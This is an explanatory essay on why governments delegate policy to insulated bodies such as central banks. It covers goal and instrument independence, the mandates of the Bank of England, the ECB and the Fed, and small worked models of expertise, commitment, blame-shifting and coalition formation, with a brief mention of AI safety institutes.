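# Delegating policy to insulated regulators: goal independence and mandates without fixed targets, from central banks to AI safety bodies

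## What does it mean to hand a policy to an insulated body?

Ministers make most government decisions, officials carry them out, and voters can punish the ministers at the next election. For some policies, governments instead give the decision to a body whose members ministers cannot easily instruct or dismiss, and accept the result. Central banks, which set interest rates, are the best-known example. Several countries treat nuclear safety in a similar way. Some have also set up technical bodies to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but there is much less agreement about what those bodies should aim for or how much freedom they should have.

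Economists and political scientists describe handing a policy to an insulated body as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. A lawmaker or government delegates when it gives another body authority to make policy decisions. Insulation consists of the rules on appointment, removal, budget and instruction that stop politicians from directing those decisions afterwards. A mandate is the legal or ministerial text that sets out what the body is for and what it may do. The Bank of England's interest-rate decisions are a good example because almost every part of the arrangement is publicly documented.

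### The Bank of England and interest rates

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) vote at least eight times a year on Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences what people pay on mortgages and earn on savings. At the meeting that ended on 4 February 2026, five members voted to hold it at 3.75% and four voted to cut it to 3.5%, according to the Bank's summary in EIN Presswire's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). If one member had switched from holding to cutting, borrowing would have become cheaper across the country. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, had no vote. A Treasury official may attend and speak but cannot vote, as the Bank explained in 1998, when the arrangement became law.

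Parliament is the principal and the committee is its agent under the *Bank of England Act 1998*. The Treasury had held a general power to give the Bank directions since 1946, and section 10 of the Act removed monetary policy from that power. Section 11 gives the Bank its objectives, which are to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Section 12 makes the Treasury a second principal by requiring it to specify, at least once a year, what price stability consists of. The Treasury does this in a public "remit letter" from the Chancellor to the Governor of the Bank. The mandate therefore combines a few words of statute that rarely change with a letter issued every year.

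In the latest letter, dated 28 October 2026, Chancellor John Healey reconfirmed an inflation target of 2%, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target and flags energy price* (2026). A target is the stated level of a measured quantity that a body must reach. The metric is the quantity being measured, in this case the 12-month rise in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which tracks the prices of what households buy. These are separate choices, and the Treasury has changed both. From 1998 to 2003 the Treasury told the committee to aim for 2.5% on a different index, the Retail Prices Index, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025), a legal history by two members of the Bank's staff. The Treasury moved to 2% on the CPI in December 2003.

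A metric is stable if it keeps tracking what it stands for over time, even under pressure to score well on it. Many metrics are not stable. Central banks once hoped to control inflation by targeting the growth of the money supply, but the relationship between money growth and inflation broke down in one country after another, as Fischer (1995) recounts in *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*. Besides being stable, the CPI has the practical advantage that the Office for National Statistics publishes it, so the committee does not measure its own performance.

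A number that somebody else publishes also gives the Bank a monitorable objective, meaning a goal that lets outsiders tell whether it is succeeding. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from 2%, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. The Chancellor's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) requires the letter to explain why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. Inflation reached 3.3% in March 2026, and the Bank of England (2026) published such a letter. There is no fine or automatic dismissal, only the duty to explain the miss in public. That is a mild sanction for a body with this much power, though central bankers do care about their reputations.

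Parliament deliberately limited the Bank's insulation. The Chancellor appoints the committee's four external members, and section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury give directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Salib and Ghazaleh explain that a direction lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, can last three months at most, and suspends the Bank's statutory objectives on monetary policy while it is in force. No Chancellor has used this power. The Bank still fits Fischer's definition of an independent central bank well enough, since the people who set monetary policy are not under the day-to-day control of the rest of the government.

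### Goals and instruments

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer split independence into two parts. A bank with goal independence chooses what monetary policy should ultimately achieve, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses the means. Their example of the second kind was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. Its contract with the government set its goals, but it decided for itself how to reach them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind, since only technical decisions would remain. Debelle and Fischer thought that politicians should set the goal and the bank should choose the instruments. Britain adopted roughly this arrangement in 1997, when the Bank of England took over control of interest rates from the Treasury.

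In practice, a fixed numerical target still leaves the agent a great deal to decide. Parliament set no deadline in the 1998 Act for returning inflation to target, and the remit lets the committee tolerate a temporary miss when a quick return would do too much damage to output. Taylor, a serving member of the committee, illustrated how much room this leaves in a March 2026 speech, *Getting the right directions*. He reported a calculation with an imaginary policymaker who, from 2020, knew everything that was coming and cared only about inflation. This policymaker raises Bank Rate above 10% in 2023, compared with an actual peak of 5.25%. Inflation still climbs past 7% and returns to target not much sooner than it really did. The result is a recession as deep as the one after the 2008 financial crisis, and longer.

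Taylor concludes that the committee took the right path. As a member he is hardly neutral, although he joined after those decisions. Whether or not he is right, choosing between the two paths means choosing how much unemployment to accept for somewhat lower inflation, which looks a lot like choosing a goal.

Appointments also make the distinction less clear. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfere. Debelle and Fischer classed such a bank as having no goal independence, because its goals are those of the person the government picked. A year later Fischer classed it as having both goal and instrument independence, and added that central bankers, like Supreme Court justices, may behave differently once in office. Both readings seem defensible, because a government that chooses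 the central banker has some say over the goal at the appointment but very little afterwards.

### A ladder of mandates

A slightly weaker sense of goal independence is more useful for most of what follows. In this sense, a body is goal independent if it decides for itself what its objective means or which level of it to aim at. Salib and Ghazaleh use the term in roughly this way. The Bank of England's committee is goal dependent in this sense, because the Treasury sets the inflation target.

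The European Central Bank (ECB) has a mandate with almost the same wording. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, the member states of the European Union made its primary objective "to maintain price stability" and required it to support the Union's general economic policies "without prejudice" to that objective. (The text is now in Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.) British drafters borrowed heavily from this wording, although Gordon Brown, the Chancellor at the time, later recalled wanting something exactly like the American objectives. The difference is that the ECB's Governing Council, rather than a minister, decides what price stability means. The Council used to aim for inflation below but close to 2%. In July 2021, without needing any government's permission, it changed the target to 2% over the medium term, measured by the Harmonised Index of Consumer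 Prices, and declared that falling short was as undesirable as overshooting.

Congress gave the US Federal Reserve employment and stable prices as goals and did not rank them. The Fed adopted a numerical inflation target only in 2012, and it chose the target itself, 2% on the price index for personal consumption expenditures. It has no fixed target for employment. Its officials therefore decide both what stable prices means and how much weight to give each goal when the two conflict, which puts the Fed closer than the ECB to goal independence in the strict 1994 sense. This difference may matter less in practice than in law. Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England, observed in 2012 that inflation targeters and dual-mandate banks had converged in practice.

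Below these are open standards, which are mandates stated in words, without a number. Besides its monetary policy job, the Bank of England must protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system, and a separate Financial Policy Committee contributes to that objective. Debelle said in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017) that the financial stability goal "has generally been left vague". On the day he reconfirmed the 2% target, Healey also wrote to the Governor about the Financial Policy Committee, but he could only make recommendations for it (Legal 500, *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee*, 2026). American nuclear regulators have a comparable mandate, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public.

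| Mandate | Who sets the goal | Who sets the number | Who can change the goal | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, monetary policy | Parliament, by statute | The Treasury: 2% on the CPI | Parliament | The Treasury, by letter |
| European Central Bank | EU member states, by treaty | The ECB's Governing Council: 2% on the harmonised index | Member states, by changing the treaty | The Governing Council |
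| US Federal Reserve | Congress: employment and stable prices, unranked | The Fed: 2% for inflation, no fixed number for employment | Congress | The Fed |
| Bank of England, financial stability | Parliament, by statute | Nobody | Parliament; the Chancellor may recommend priorities | No number exists |
| US nuclear safety | Congress: "adequate protection" | Nobody, in the mandate itself | Congress | No number exists; the regulator interprets the words |

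Real mandates do not always fit one category. In Australia and Canada, the government and the central bank agree on the inflation target. Even where a minister sets the target, that power has limits. A House of Lords committee argued in 1999 that the Treasury could not call a high single-figure inflation rate "price stability" without an amendment to the Act.

How easily the principal can rewrite the goal matters as much as who wrote it. New Zealand's Labour government put employment on a par with price stability in 2019, and its successor removed the employment goal after the 2023 election. No single government could change the ECB's mandate this way, because it is set by a treaty that member states cannot amend alone.

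### Insulation without goal independence, and the reverse

A well-insulated body does not necessarily choose its own goals. Outside an emergency, the UK Treasury cannot interfere with the Bank of England's interest-rate decisions, but it sets the goals they serve. New Zealand in the early 1990s was a sharper case. The government had spelled out the central bank's goals in a contract, yet Debelle and Fischer point out that the bank would rate as completely independent under a rival definition, which counts freedom from political interference in the pursuit of low inflation.

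According to the same paper, most indices of central bank independence score a bank higher the more exclusively the law commits it to protecting the value of the currency. In studies that use these indices, lawmakers have often fixed the goal of an "independent" bank. Evidence that such banks do well is therefore weak evidence for letting a body pick its own goal.

The reverse combination, in which a body chooses its own goals but isn't insulated from ministers, gets less attention. Before 1998 no statute defined the Bank of England's purpose, and senior officials preferred this because they feared that a written objective would limit their freedom. The Treasury could still direct them. The example is imperfect because ministers controlled interest rates throughout, so a hypothetical one may be clearer. Suppose that a minister creates a food agency, asks it to keep food "acceptably safe"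 and lets it decide what that means, but can dismiss its head at any time. The agency has goal independence only while the minister accepts its definition.

Much of the current argument about AI concerns bodies whose place on both scales is unsettled. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises government, usually without regulatory powers. A standards body is an organisation, often private, that writes technical norms that the law may then rely on. Whether governments should give such bodies real authority, and on what terms, depends largely on whether delegation to an insulated body helps governments hold their coalitions together, and whether a body can have a goal-independent mandate when the risk it handles has no stable measure, like the CPI, that outsiders can check it against.

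## Why would elected politicians give power away?

Politicians work hard to gain control over policy, yet they sometimes hand it to an insulated body. Scholars have four main explanations. Politicians may lack knowledge that an agency has. They may want to make a promise the public will believe, which is easier if someone else has to keep it. They may want someone else to take the blame when things go wrong, or they may want to stop the next government from undoing their work. Some scholars add that delegation keeps coalition partners from quarrelling. Several of these explanations can apply to the same decision, but they lead to different predictions about which policies politicians give away.

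### Expertise

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compare the US Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a component or buy it. Congress can write a detailed law itself, but its committees then have to gather the information, and members trade favours along the way. It can also leave the details to an agency that knows the subject, but officials may then pursue their own aims rather than those of Congress, a problem known as drift.

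A small model with invented numbers shows how these costs trade off. Suppose a lawmaker wants some outcome to equal zero, and her loss is the square of the outcome's distance from zero. The outcome is the policy plus a shock, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the agency sees the shock before choosing the policy.

If the lawmaker decides alone, her best choice is to set the policy at zero and accept the outcome the shock produces. Her expected loss is the average of the squared shock, which is 1/3. The agency can cancel the shock, but it aims for an outcome of *b* rather than zero. It sets the policy at *b* minus the shock, so the outcome is always *b* and the lawmaker's loss is *b*². She therefore does better by delegating when *b*² is less than 1/3, or when *b* is under about 0.58.

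The model predicts that lawmakers will delegate more readily to agencies whose aims are close to their own, which political scientists call the ally principle. It also predicts that they will delegate more when they know less. For example, if the shock ran from −2 to 2, the lawmaker would lose 4/3 by acting alone, so she would accept an agency up to about 1.15 away.

Lawmakers can also delegate with limits. A lawmaker who gives full discretion to an agency with *b* = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Suppose she instead forbids any policy above 0.5. The agency wants to exceed this ceiling whenever the shock is negative, which is half the time. The outcome is then spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of always being 0.5, and her overall expected loss drops to about 0.17. The ceiling limits the agency's bias but also keeps it from making full use of its knowledge. With the best ceiling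 for each value of *b*, delegation beats acting alone until *b* reaches 1, so a lawmaker who can write limits into the law should be willing to use agencies that she wouldn't otherwise trust.

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few results in this literature require a lawmaker who dislikes risk. The example fits this finding. If her loss is the size of the miss rather than its square, her average loss from acting alone is 1/2, and she still does better by delegating when *b* is under 0.5. Many more results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is equally large whatever the policy. That seems doubtful in practice. A lawmaker can often stay close to an existing policy whose effects she roughly knows, which makes her loss from acting alone smaller than the model implies.

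The ally principle, that a lawmaker should delegate to someone who shares her aims, can fail when an agency has more than one layer. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010), a graduate student's draft, splits the agency into a boss and career staff, whom the boss can overrule only with some effort. Suppose the lawmaker wants 0, the staff want 1, and the boss steps in only if the outcome would be more than 0.3 from the boss's own aim. The staff will then choose a policy exactly 0.3 above the boss's aim. A boss who wants 0, like the lawmaker, delivers 0.3, while a boss who wants −0.3 delivers 0, so the lawmaker does better with the boss who disagrees with her.

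Lobbying can also give a legislature a reason to want an agency whose aims differ somewhat from its own. In Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty's *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?* (2005), a lobbyist chooses whether to approach the legislature or the agency. If the two have different aims, the legislature learns something about the lobbyist from that choice. It would learn less if the agency shared its aims perfectly.

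The evidence for the expertise explanation is mixed. Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 important American laws passed after the Second World War and measured the share of provisions that gave the executive authority to make policy. Congress delegated most in bills from the Armed Services Committee and least in bills from a group that included the tax-writing and budget committees. It also delegated less, and added more constraints, when the president came from the other party, as the model predicts if a hostile president means a larger *b*. But a study of American state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, described in Jo's literature review, found no link between divided government and delegation. These tests are indirect, because researchers have no good measure of what agencies want.

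Tax law is highly technical, yet Congress keeps control of it. Only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority. Epstein and O'Halloran explain this by the political value of granting tax breaks to organised groups. Politicians hold on to decisions that win them support, even where expertise may make delegation useful.

### Commitment

The second explanation holds even if the government knows as much as the agency. Fernández-Albertos (2015), in *The Politics of Central Bank Independence*, traces it to Kydland and Prescott (1977) and Barro and Gordon (1983). A government can give the economy a temporary boost by allowing more inflation than people expect. People know this, so they come to expect the inflation, and the boost disappears while the inflation stays. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce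 is no longer the best plan to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

The standard model fits in two lines:

- Loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²
- y = π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on their wages. Output, y, is the percentage by which the economy runs above its normal level, and it rises only when inflation is higher than expected. The government wants output to be k, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. This example uses λ = 0.5 and k = 4.

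If the government can bind itself to zero inflation, people expect zero, output stays at its normal level, and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4. If people believe the promise but the government is free to break it, its best choice is inflation of about 1.33%, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to about 2.67, so the government does better by breaking its promise.

People can work out the government's choice too. Whatever inflation rate πᵉ they expect, the government's best choice is (πᵉ + 4)/3. If they expect 1.33%, they get 1.78%, and if they expect 1.78%, they get 1.93%. The only expectation that comes true is 2%, which is λ times k. Output is then back to normal, and the loss is 6, with 2 from inflation and 4 from output. The government ends up worse off than if it had been unable to choose, even though it made the best choice available at every step.

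Rogoff's inflation-averse, or "conservative", banker puts less weight on output. A banker with weight β instead of 0.5 produces average inflation of 4β, so a small β nearly removes the problem. The drawback appears when output suffers a shock that the banker sees but that people could not foresee when they agreed their wages. The banker lets inflation rise to cushion a bad shock, and output absorbs the remaining 1/(1 + β) of it, so a conservative banker cushions less.

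The table shows the result when shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The last column uses the government's own weight of 0.5 because it measures the loss the government cares about.

| Who decides | Weight on output | Average inflation | Fall in output after a shock of −3 | Government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, free to choose | 0.5 | 2% | 2.0 | 7.50 |
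| Conservative banker | 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.7 | 5.98 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 6.25 |
| Government that keeps its promise on average but still cushions shocks | 0.5 | 0% | 2.0 | 5.50 |

The best weight for the banker in this example is about 0.14. In this model, a somewhat conservative banker always does better than the government, and one who cares only about inflation is never the best choice. If shocks are large enough (a standard deviation above about 4.9 here), a banker who cares only about inflation does worse than the government. Taylor's imaginary policymaker, who ignored output and caused a long recession, is a real-economy version of the third row. The outcome in the fourth row is better than any banker can achieve, and economists later proposed performance contracts for central bankers partly to reach it.

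A government that cannot keep a promise about inflation might also break a promise not to interfere with the central bank. The usual answer is that interfering is slower and more visible than breaking a promise about inflation. The British Treasury's emergency power over interest rates, for example, soon lapses without Parliament's approval. Such limits make interference harder, though not impossible. Fernández-Albertos recounts that Helmut Schmidt, as West German Chancellor, threatened to use his majority to change the statute of the Bundesbank, the central bank most often held up as a model.

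### The record on inflation

If the commitment explanation is right, countries with independent central banks should have lower inflation without losing output. The 1970s seemed a good test because rich countries faced similar oil shocks with very different results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), inflation that decade averaged 4.9% a year in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland, but 12.5% in Italy and 12.6% in Britain. An early index by Bade and Parkin, covering 12 countries, had rated the German and Swiss central banks the most independent.

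The best-known study is Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. It found that countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, and found no sign that this came with slower growth or higher unemployment. Fischer thought results of this kind were the strongest intellectual support for independence.

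A correlation among 16 countries leaves a lot of room for other explanations. The economist Adam Posen argued that some countries dislike inflation more than others, partly because their financial sectors are politically strong, and that this dislike leads them both to keep inflation low and to set up independent central banks. Germany's low inflation also depended on wage bargaining. Fernández-Albertos notes that employers and unions there coordinated wages in ways that made the Bundesbank's job easier.

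The Congressional Research Service raised a different problem with what the indices measure. Besides the price stability goal, they cover how far politicians control appointments and whether the bank must lend to the government. The goal and the limits on lending are associated with low inflation, and the limits seem to explain the results. The measures of political insulation had a negligible effect. The early studies are therefore weaker evidence for insulation than economists often assumed. They may be better evidence of what happens when a government cannot print money to cover its deficits.

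The Service's own table is another reason to think that central bank reform may not explain all of the fall in inflation. Average inflation across 18 industrial countries fell from 9.7% in the 1970s to 2.2% in 2000–2006, while many governments were making their central banks more independent. It also fell to 1.7% in Germany and 1.0% in Switzerland, but their central banks were already at the top of the index, so reform cannot explain the fall there.

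Studies of more countries have weakened the finding without overturning it. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) examined some sixty countries from 1973 onwards and found that central bank independence mattered little for inflation after controlling for factors such as openness to trade. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured results showing a strong effect, but some effect remained after correcting for this.

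The newest work suggests that a central bank can be independent in law but not in practice. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates how politically independent each governor looked at the time, using biographies, press coverage and survey responses from 262 economists. Legal reforms did not bring more independent governors. Where central banks controlled monetary policy, reforms meant to protect governors from politicians were associated with more political appointments. A likely reason is that politicians who can no longer give the bank orders have more to gain from choosing who runs it.

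The governors themselves seem to matter. A governor one standard deviation more independent was associated with inflation that was 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. Ioannidou and colleagues do not claim that the governors caused this, since governments may make more political appointments when inflation is already high. Their data from financial markets are somewhat better evidence of causation. Government bond returns rose by 0.12% over the 11 days around the announcement of a governor who was more independent by the same amount, which suggests that investors expected a difference.

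The evidence moderately supports the commitment explanation. Independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, but it is still unclear how much of that effect comes from insulation rather than from a clear goal and limits on lending to the government.

### Shifting the blame

Politicians may also delegate because they expect the decision to be unpopular. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in the early 1980s that legislators may prefer to regulate through an agency because voters find it harder to trace the costs back to them. Alesina and Tabellini developed the idea in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, arguing that politicians delegate risky policies and keep those that let them hand out benefits.

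The balance of credit and blame can decide whether a minister delegates, even when the size of the risk stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident has a 10% chance of happening each year whoever is in charge. If it happens, the minister loses 50 units of popularity if the decision was hers and 20 if an agency made it. In a year without an accident, she gains 2 units if she is in charge and nothing otherwise. Her expected change in popularity is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 if she keeps control and −0.1 × 20 = −2 if she delegates, so she delegates. If a year without an accident gained her 5 units, keeping control would give −0.5, and she would keep it, although the public would be no more or less safe.

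Airline safety fits this pattern. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that politicians get no thanks for a year without crashes but face intense scrutiny after a crash. They add that Congress and the executive want much the same thing here and that failures are easy to see. The expertise explanation also predicts delegation here, so airline safety is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

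Their account of American military bases separates these explanations better. After nearly 500 closures following the Vietnam War, Congress required a full environmental study before any further closure, which stopped closures for about twelve years. By the late 1980s many members wanted to save money by closing bases, but none wanted to vote to close one in their own district. Democrats also distrusted the Defense Department, with some reason. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed a list of closures in which over 99% of the lost jobs were in Democratic districts.

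In 1988 Congress let a twelve-member commission choose which military bases to close. The Defense Secretary had to accept or reject its list as a whole. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless both houses of Congress passed a resolution against it, and Congress could not remove individual bases either. The commission proposed closing 86 bases and reorganising 54 more, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to block the list. Congress used nearly the same procedure in 1991, 1993 and 1995.

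Epstein and O'Halloran argue that better policy was not the main reason for the base-closure commission, because Congress could have created one at any point in the previous twelve years. Members of Congress also required each closure to pay for itself within six years. A Virginia congressman had asked for this rule because Fort Monroe, in his state, still contained unexploded Confederate shells and would cost too much to clean up. The fort survived, and the episode is fairly good evidence that politicians can give away the blame and still protect some of what they care about.

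### Binding the next government

Terry Moe, a political scientist, gave a fourth explanation in work published around 1990. Whoever wins an election can use public authority only until somebody else wins. A government that expects to lose may therefore prefer an agency it can't easily direct, because its successors won't be able to direct it easily either. Moe thought this often produces badly designed agencies, since the winners add rules to protect them and opponents who can extract a compromise add rules to hamper them. He later complained, in *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, that technical issues had come to dominate the theory and that its standard models could mislead.

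Two parties that take turns in office can both gain from delegation. Suppose one party wants a policy of 0, the other wants 1, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants. The party in office can impose its own policy or create an insulated body that will keep the policy at 0.5. With the body, each party loses 0.25 per term. Without it, a party loses nothing while in office and 1 while out. A party that expects to lose half of all elections would lose 0.5 per term on average, so it gains from the body if it cares enough about the future. A party that expects to win more than three elections in four does better by keeping control.

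A policy's quality can also help protect it from reversal. In a model by Sasso, an expert agent makes a policy good enough that a successor with different views would rather keep it than start again. In the example above, a successor who wants 1 would keep a policy of 0.5 if its quality were worth at least 0.25 to him. This type of lock-in depends on the agency's competence as well as its legal protection.

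There is little evidence that governments make central banks independent to lock in their policies. If right-wing governments want low inflation more than their opponents do, they should be the ones to set up independent banks, especially when they expect to lose office. Fernández-Albertos reports that a large statistical study by Gilardi in 2007 found no such pattern. Margaret Thatcher resisted an independent Bank of England partly because she thought it would make voters less afraid of electing Labour. The simple lock-in model doesn't account for the electoral advantage a government can lose by making its opponents seem safer.

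### Which explanations need a measurable goal?

The expertise explanation does not require a numerical target. The lawmaker in the first model does have to know roughly how far the agency's aims are from hers. American law has many mandates without numbers. The Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, required the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. But if nobody can measure the outcome, the lawmaker cannot easily tell afterwards whether a bad result came from the agency's aims or from bad luck, so she has to rely more on whom she appoints and on the limits she writes into the law.

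Of the reasons to delegate, commitment comes closest to needing a measurable target, because a promise works only if people believe it, and a number makes it easier to see whether someone has broken it. Governments in less open political systems have often promised a fixed exchange rate, which anyone can check, instead of creating an independent central bank. Fernández-Albertos credits the explanation to Broz, who argued that outsiders have little reason to trust a supposedly independent body in such a system. The market reactions that Ioannidou and colleagues found were also stronger where the central bank had no explicit inflation target and the country was outside the euro, since it matters more who the governor is when there is no target.

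Still, a measure of the final outcome may not be necessary. Rogoff's banker needs no target, because people know that the banker dislikes inflation. Or suppose a government promises never to license an unsafe dam, and a company then spends billions building one. The government will be tempted to license it anyway. An insulated regulator could make the promise believable even without a reliable measure of the dam's risk, because everyone can see whether the regulator ever refuses a licence. People need to observe some conduct that a weak regulator would find hard to imitate.

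Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet show in a model with two political factions that a narrow mandate is credible when the policymaker's bias comes from time inconsistency, because a government that regrets its own short-term temptations has a reason to leave the mandate alone. A policymaker who simply wants something different from society has no such reason, so the mandate is not credible.

Politicians can shift blame to a regulator without giving it a numerical target, as long as voters see it as separate from them. Setting a target could even backfire, since voters might blame the politician who chose it for choosing badly. Politicians who want to lock in a policy do not need a number either, but they do need a mandate that their successors cannot easily reinterpret. If the mandate is vague, a new government can change the policy without changing the law, by appointing people who interpret the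 mandate differently. The political appointments that followed central bank reforms suggest that this risk is real, and it is probably greater for a body without a fixed target.

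## Does delegation help governments manage coalitions?

Where no party wins a majority, several parties usually have to govern together, and one of them will run the ministry that handles whatever they disagree about. If the others expect the minister to follow her own party's line, they may refuse to join the government or leave it later. Handing the issue to a body outside the government could solve this, because none of the partners would then control it. Unlike the commitment theory, this explanation requires only that the partners distrust one another, so it works even if the public believes every promise the government makes.

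*Goal-Independent Central Banks* (Crowe, 2006), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper later published in a journal (Crowe, 2008), builds a model around this idea to predict when politicians will delegate. The model is a coalition-formation game, in which the players choose whom to join and on what platform. The expertise and commitment theories explain what a government already in office will delegate, but in this game delegating can be what gets the government into office.

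Crowe's argument depends on goal independence. If the finance minister still set the central bank's goal, the coalition partners would disagree over that goal instead.

### Two partners and one ministry

A small game with invented numbers shows the logic, though it is much simpler than a full model of coalition formation. Two parties could form a government. One wants policy on some issue to be 0, the other wants 4, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its own position. Governing together is worth 6 to each party because it brings ministerial posts and the policies they agree on. If they don't form a government, each gets zero.

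The parties first decide whether to govern together. If they do, each has an even chance of getting the ministry that handles the issue. The new minister can set any policy and will choose her own party's position, so her party loses nothing and the other party loses 4², or 16. Each party therefore expects a loss of 8, which is more than the 6 that governing is worth, and the coalition doesn't form.

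Now suppose the parties can agree beforehand to give the issue to a body that will keep the policy at 2. Each then loses 4 for certain instead of risking a loss of 16. Each also gains 6, so they form the government.

The parties gain from delegation here only because they dislike risk. If a party's loss equaled the distance between the policy and its preferred position, each party would lose 2 on average whether the ministry or the body set policy, so delegation would make no difference. Bendor and Meirowitz found that few results about delegation require politicians who dislike risk, but this one does. Each party has to mind a large defeat more than twice as much as a defeat half that size. That seems plausible for an issue on which a party has made public promises, and less so for one its voters barely notice.

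Whether delegation helps also depends on how much the parties disagree. If their positions are a distance *d* apart, each loses *d*²/2 on average under the ministry and *d*²/4 under a body halfway between them. Since governing is worth 6, parties less than about 3.5 apart will govern together without delegating, and parties more than about 4.9 apart won't govern together even if they can delegate. Delegation changes the outcome only between those distances. A study that looks for steadily more delegation as parties move further apart could therefore underestimate the effect or miss it.

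The coalition also depends on the body's position. The party that wants 0 does better by staying out of the government if the body is above √6, or about 2.45, and the party that wants 4 does better by staying out if the body is below about 1.55.

Insulation matters because a minister who can reset the body's goal will move it to her own party's position, which returns each party's expected loss to 8. But if ministers can reset the goal in only a share *p* of cases, each party's expected loss is 4 + 4*p*, so the coalition still forms as long as *p* is below one half.

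The partners also need to know roughly what the body will do. Suppose its position averages 2 but varies. A party's expected loss is the squared distance to the average, which is 4, plus the variance. If the variance is above 2 (a standard deviation of about 1.4), the loss exceeds 6 and the coalition fails. The coalition can tolerate less variance if the body leans to one side. If its average is 2.2, the party that wants 0 will accept a variance of only 1.16.

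| Who decides the policy | Policy | Expected loss, party wanting 0 | Expected loss, party wanting 4 | Does the coalition form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever party gets the ministry | 0 or 4, equally likely | 8 | 8 | No |
| Body fixed at 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Body fixed at 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | No |
| Body at 2, but ministers reset it a quarter of the time | Mostly 2, otherwise 0 or 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
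| Body that averages 2, variance 1 | Usually near 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Body that averages 2, variance 3 | Often far from 2 | 7 | 7 | No |

The ministry produces an average policy of 2, with a variance of 4, and the body improves on it only by being more predictable. A published number, such as a 2% inflation target, helps because the coalition partners know in advance roughly what the body will aim for. A body with a vague mandate could hold the same coalition together, but only if the partners could predict how it would read the mandate.

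### Why a coalition agreement may not be enough

*A Political Explanation of Variations in Central Bank Independence* (Bernhard 1998) gives a reason why writing "policy stays at 2" into a coalition agreement might not work as an alternative to creating a body. Ministers know more about monetary policy than their coalition partners or their own party's backbenchers (legislators who hold no government post). A partner who sees interest rates fall can't easily tell whether the economy needed a cut or the minister is favouring her own voters.

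With the same numbers, suppose the minister's party wants 0 and has agreed to 2. If she keeps the agreement, her party gets 6 − 4 = 2. If she breaks it and the partner doesn't notice, her party gets 6. If the partner notices, it leaves the coalition, because staying would give it 6 − 16 = −10, and her party gets 0. So she breaks the agreement unless the partner would catch her at least two times in three. If partners can monitor a ministry that well, the agreement holds without delegation. Otherwise, a party will expect the other to break the agreement and refuse to sign it.

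Bernhard's theory has two conditions for an independent central bank. Ministers, backbenchers and coalition partners must have different incentives on monetary policy, and ministers must fear that the others will withdraw their support over a dispute. The second condition fails if, for example, the junior partner is polling so badly that it would lose more by leaving the government than by accepting a policy it dislikes. It will then stay, and the minister who controls monetary policy has no reason to give up that control.

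Once backbenchers are included, a single-party government can have the same problem as a coalition. According to Bernhard's *Banking on Reform*, politicians adopted an independent central bank where conflict inside a party threatened its hold on office. Reform was slow or never came where parties were sheltered from the political consequences of economic change. The book applies the same reasoning to the European single currency. Moving monetary policy to the European level took a divisive issue off the domestic agenda and let politicians rebuild their support on other issues. The historian Harold James, whose work Fernández-Albertos reviews, gives more credit to the promotion of an idea than to any set of economic interests. Both accounts could be right, since an idea already in circulation may be convenient for a divided party.

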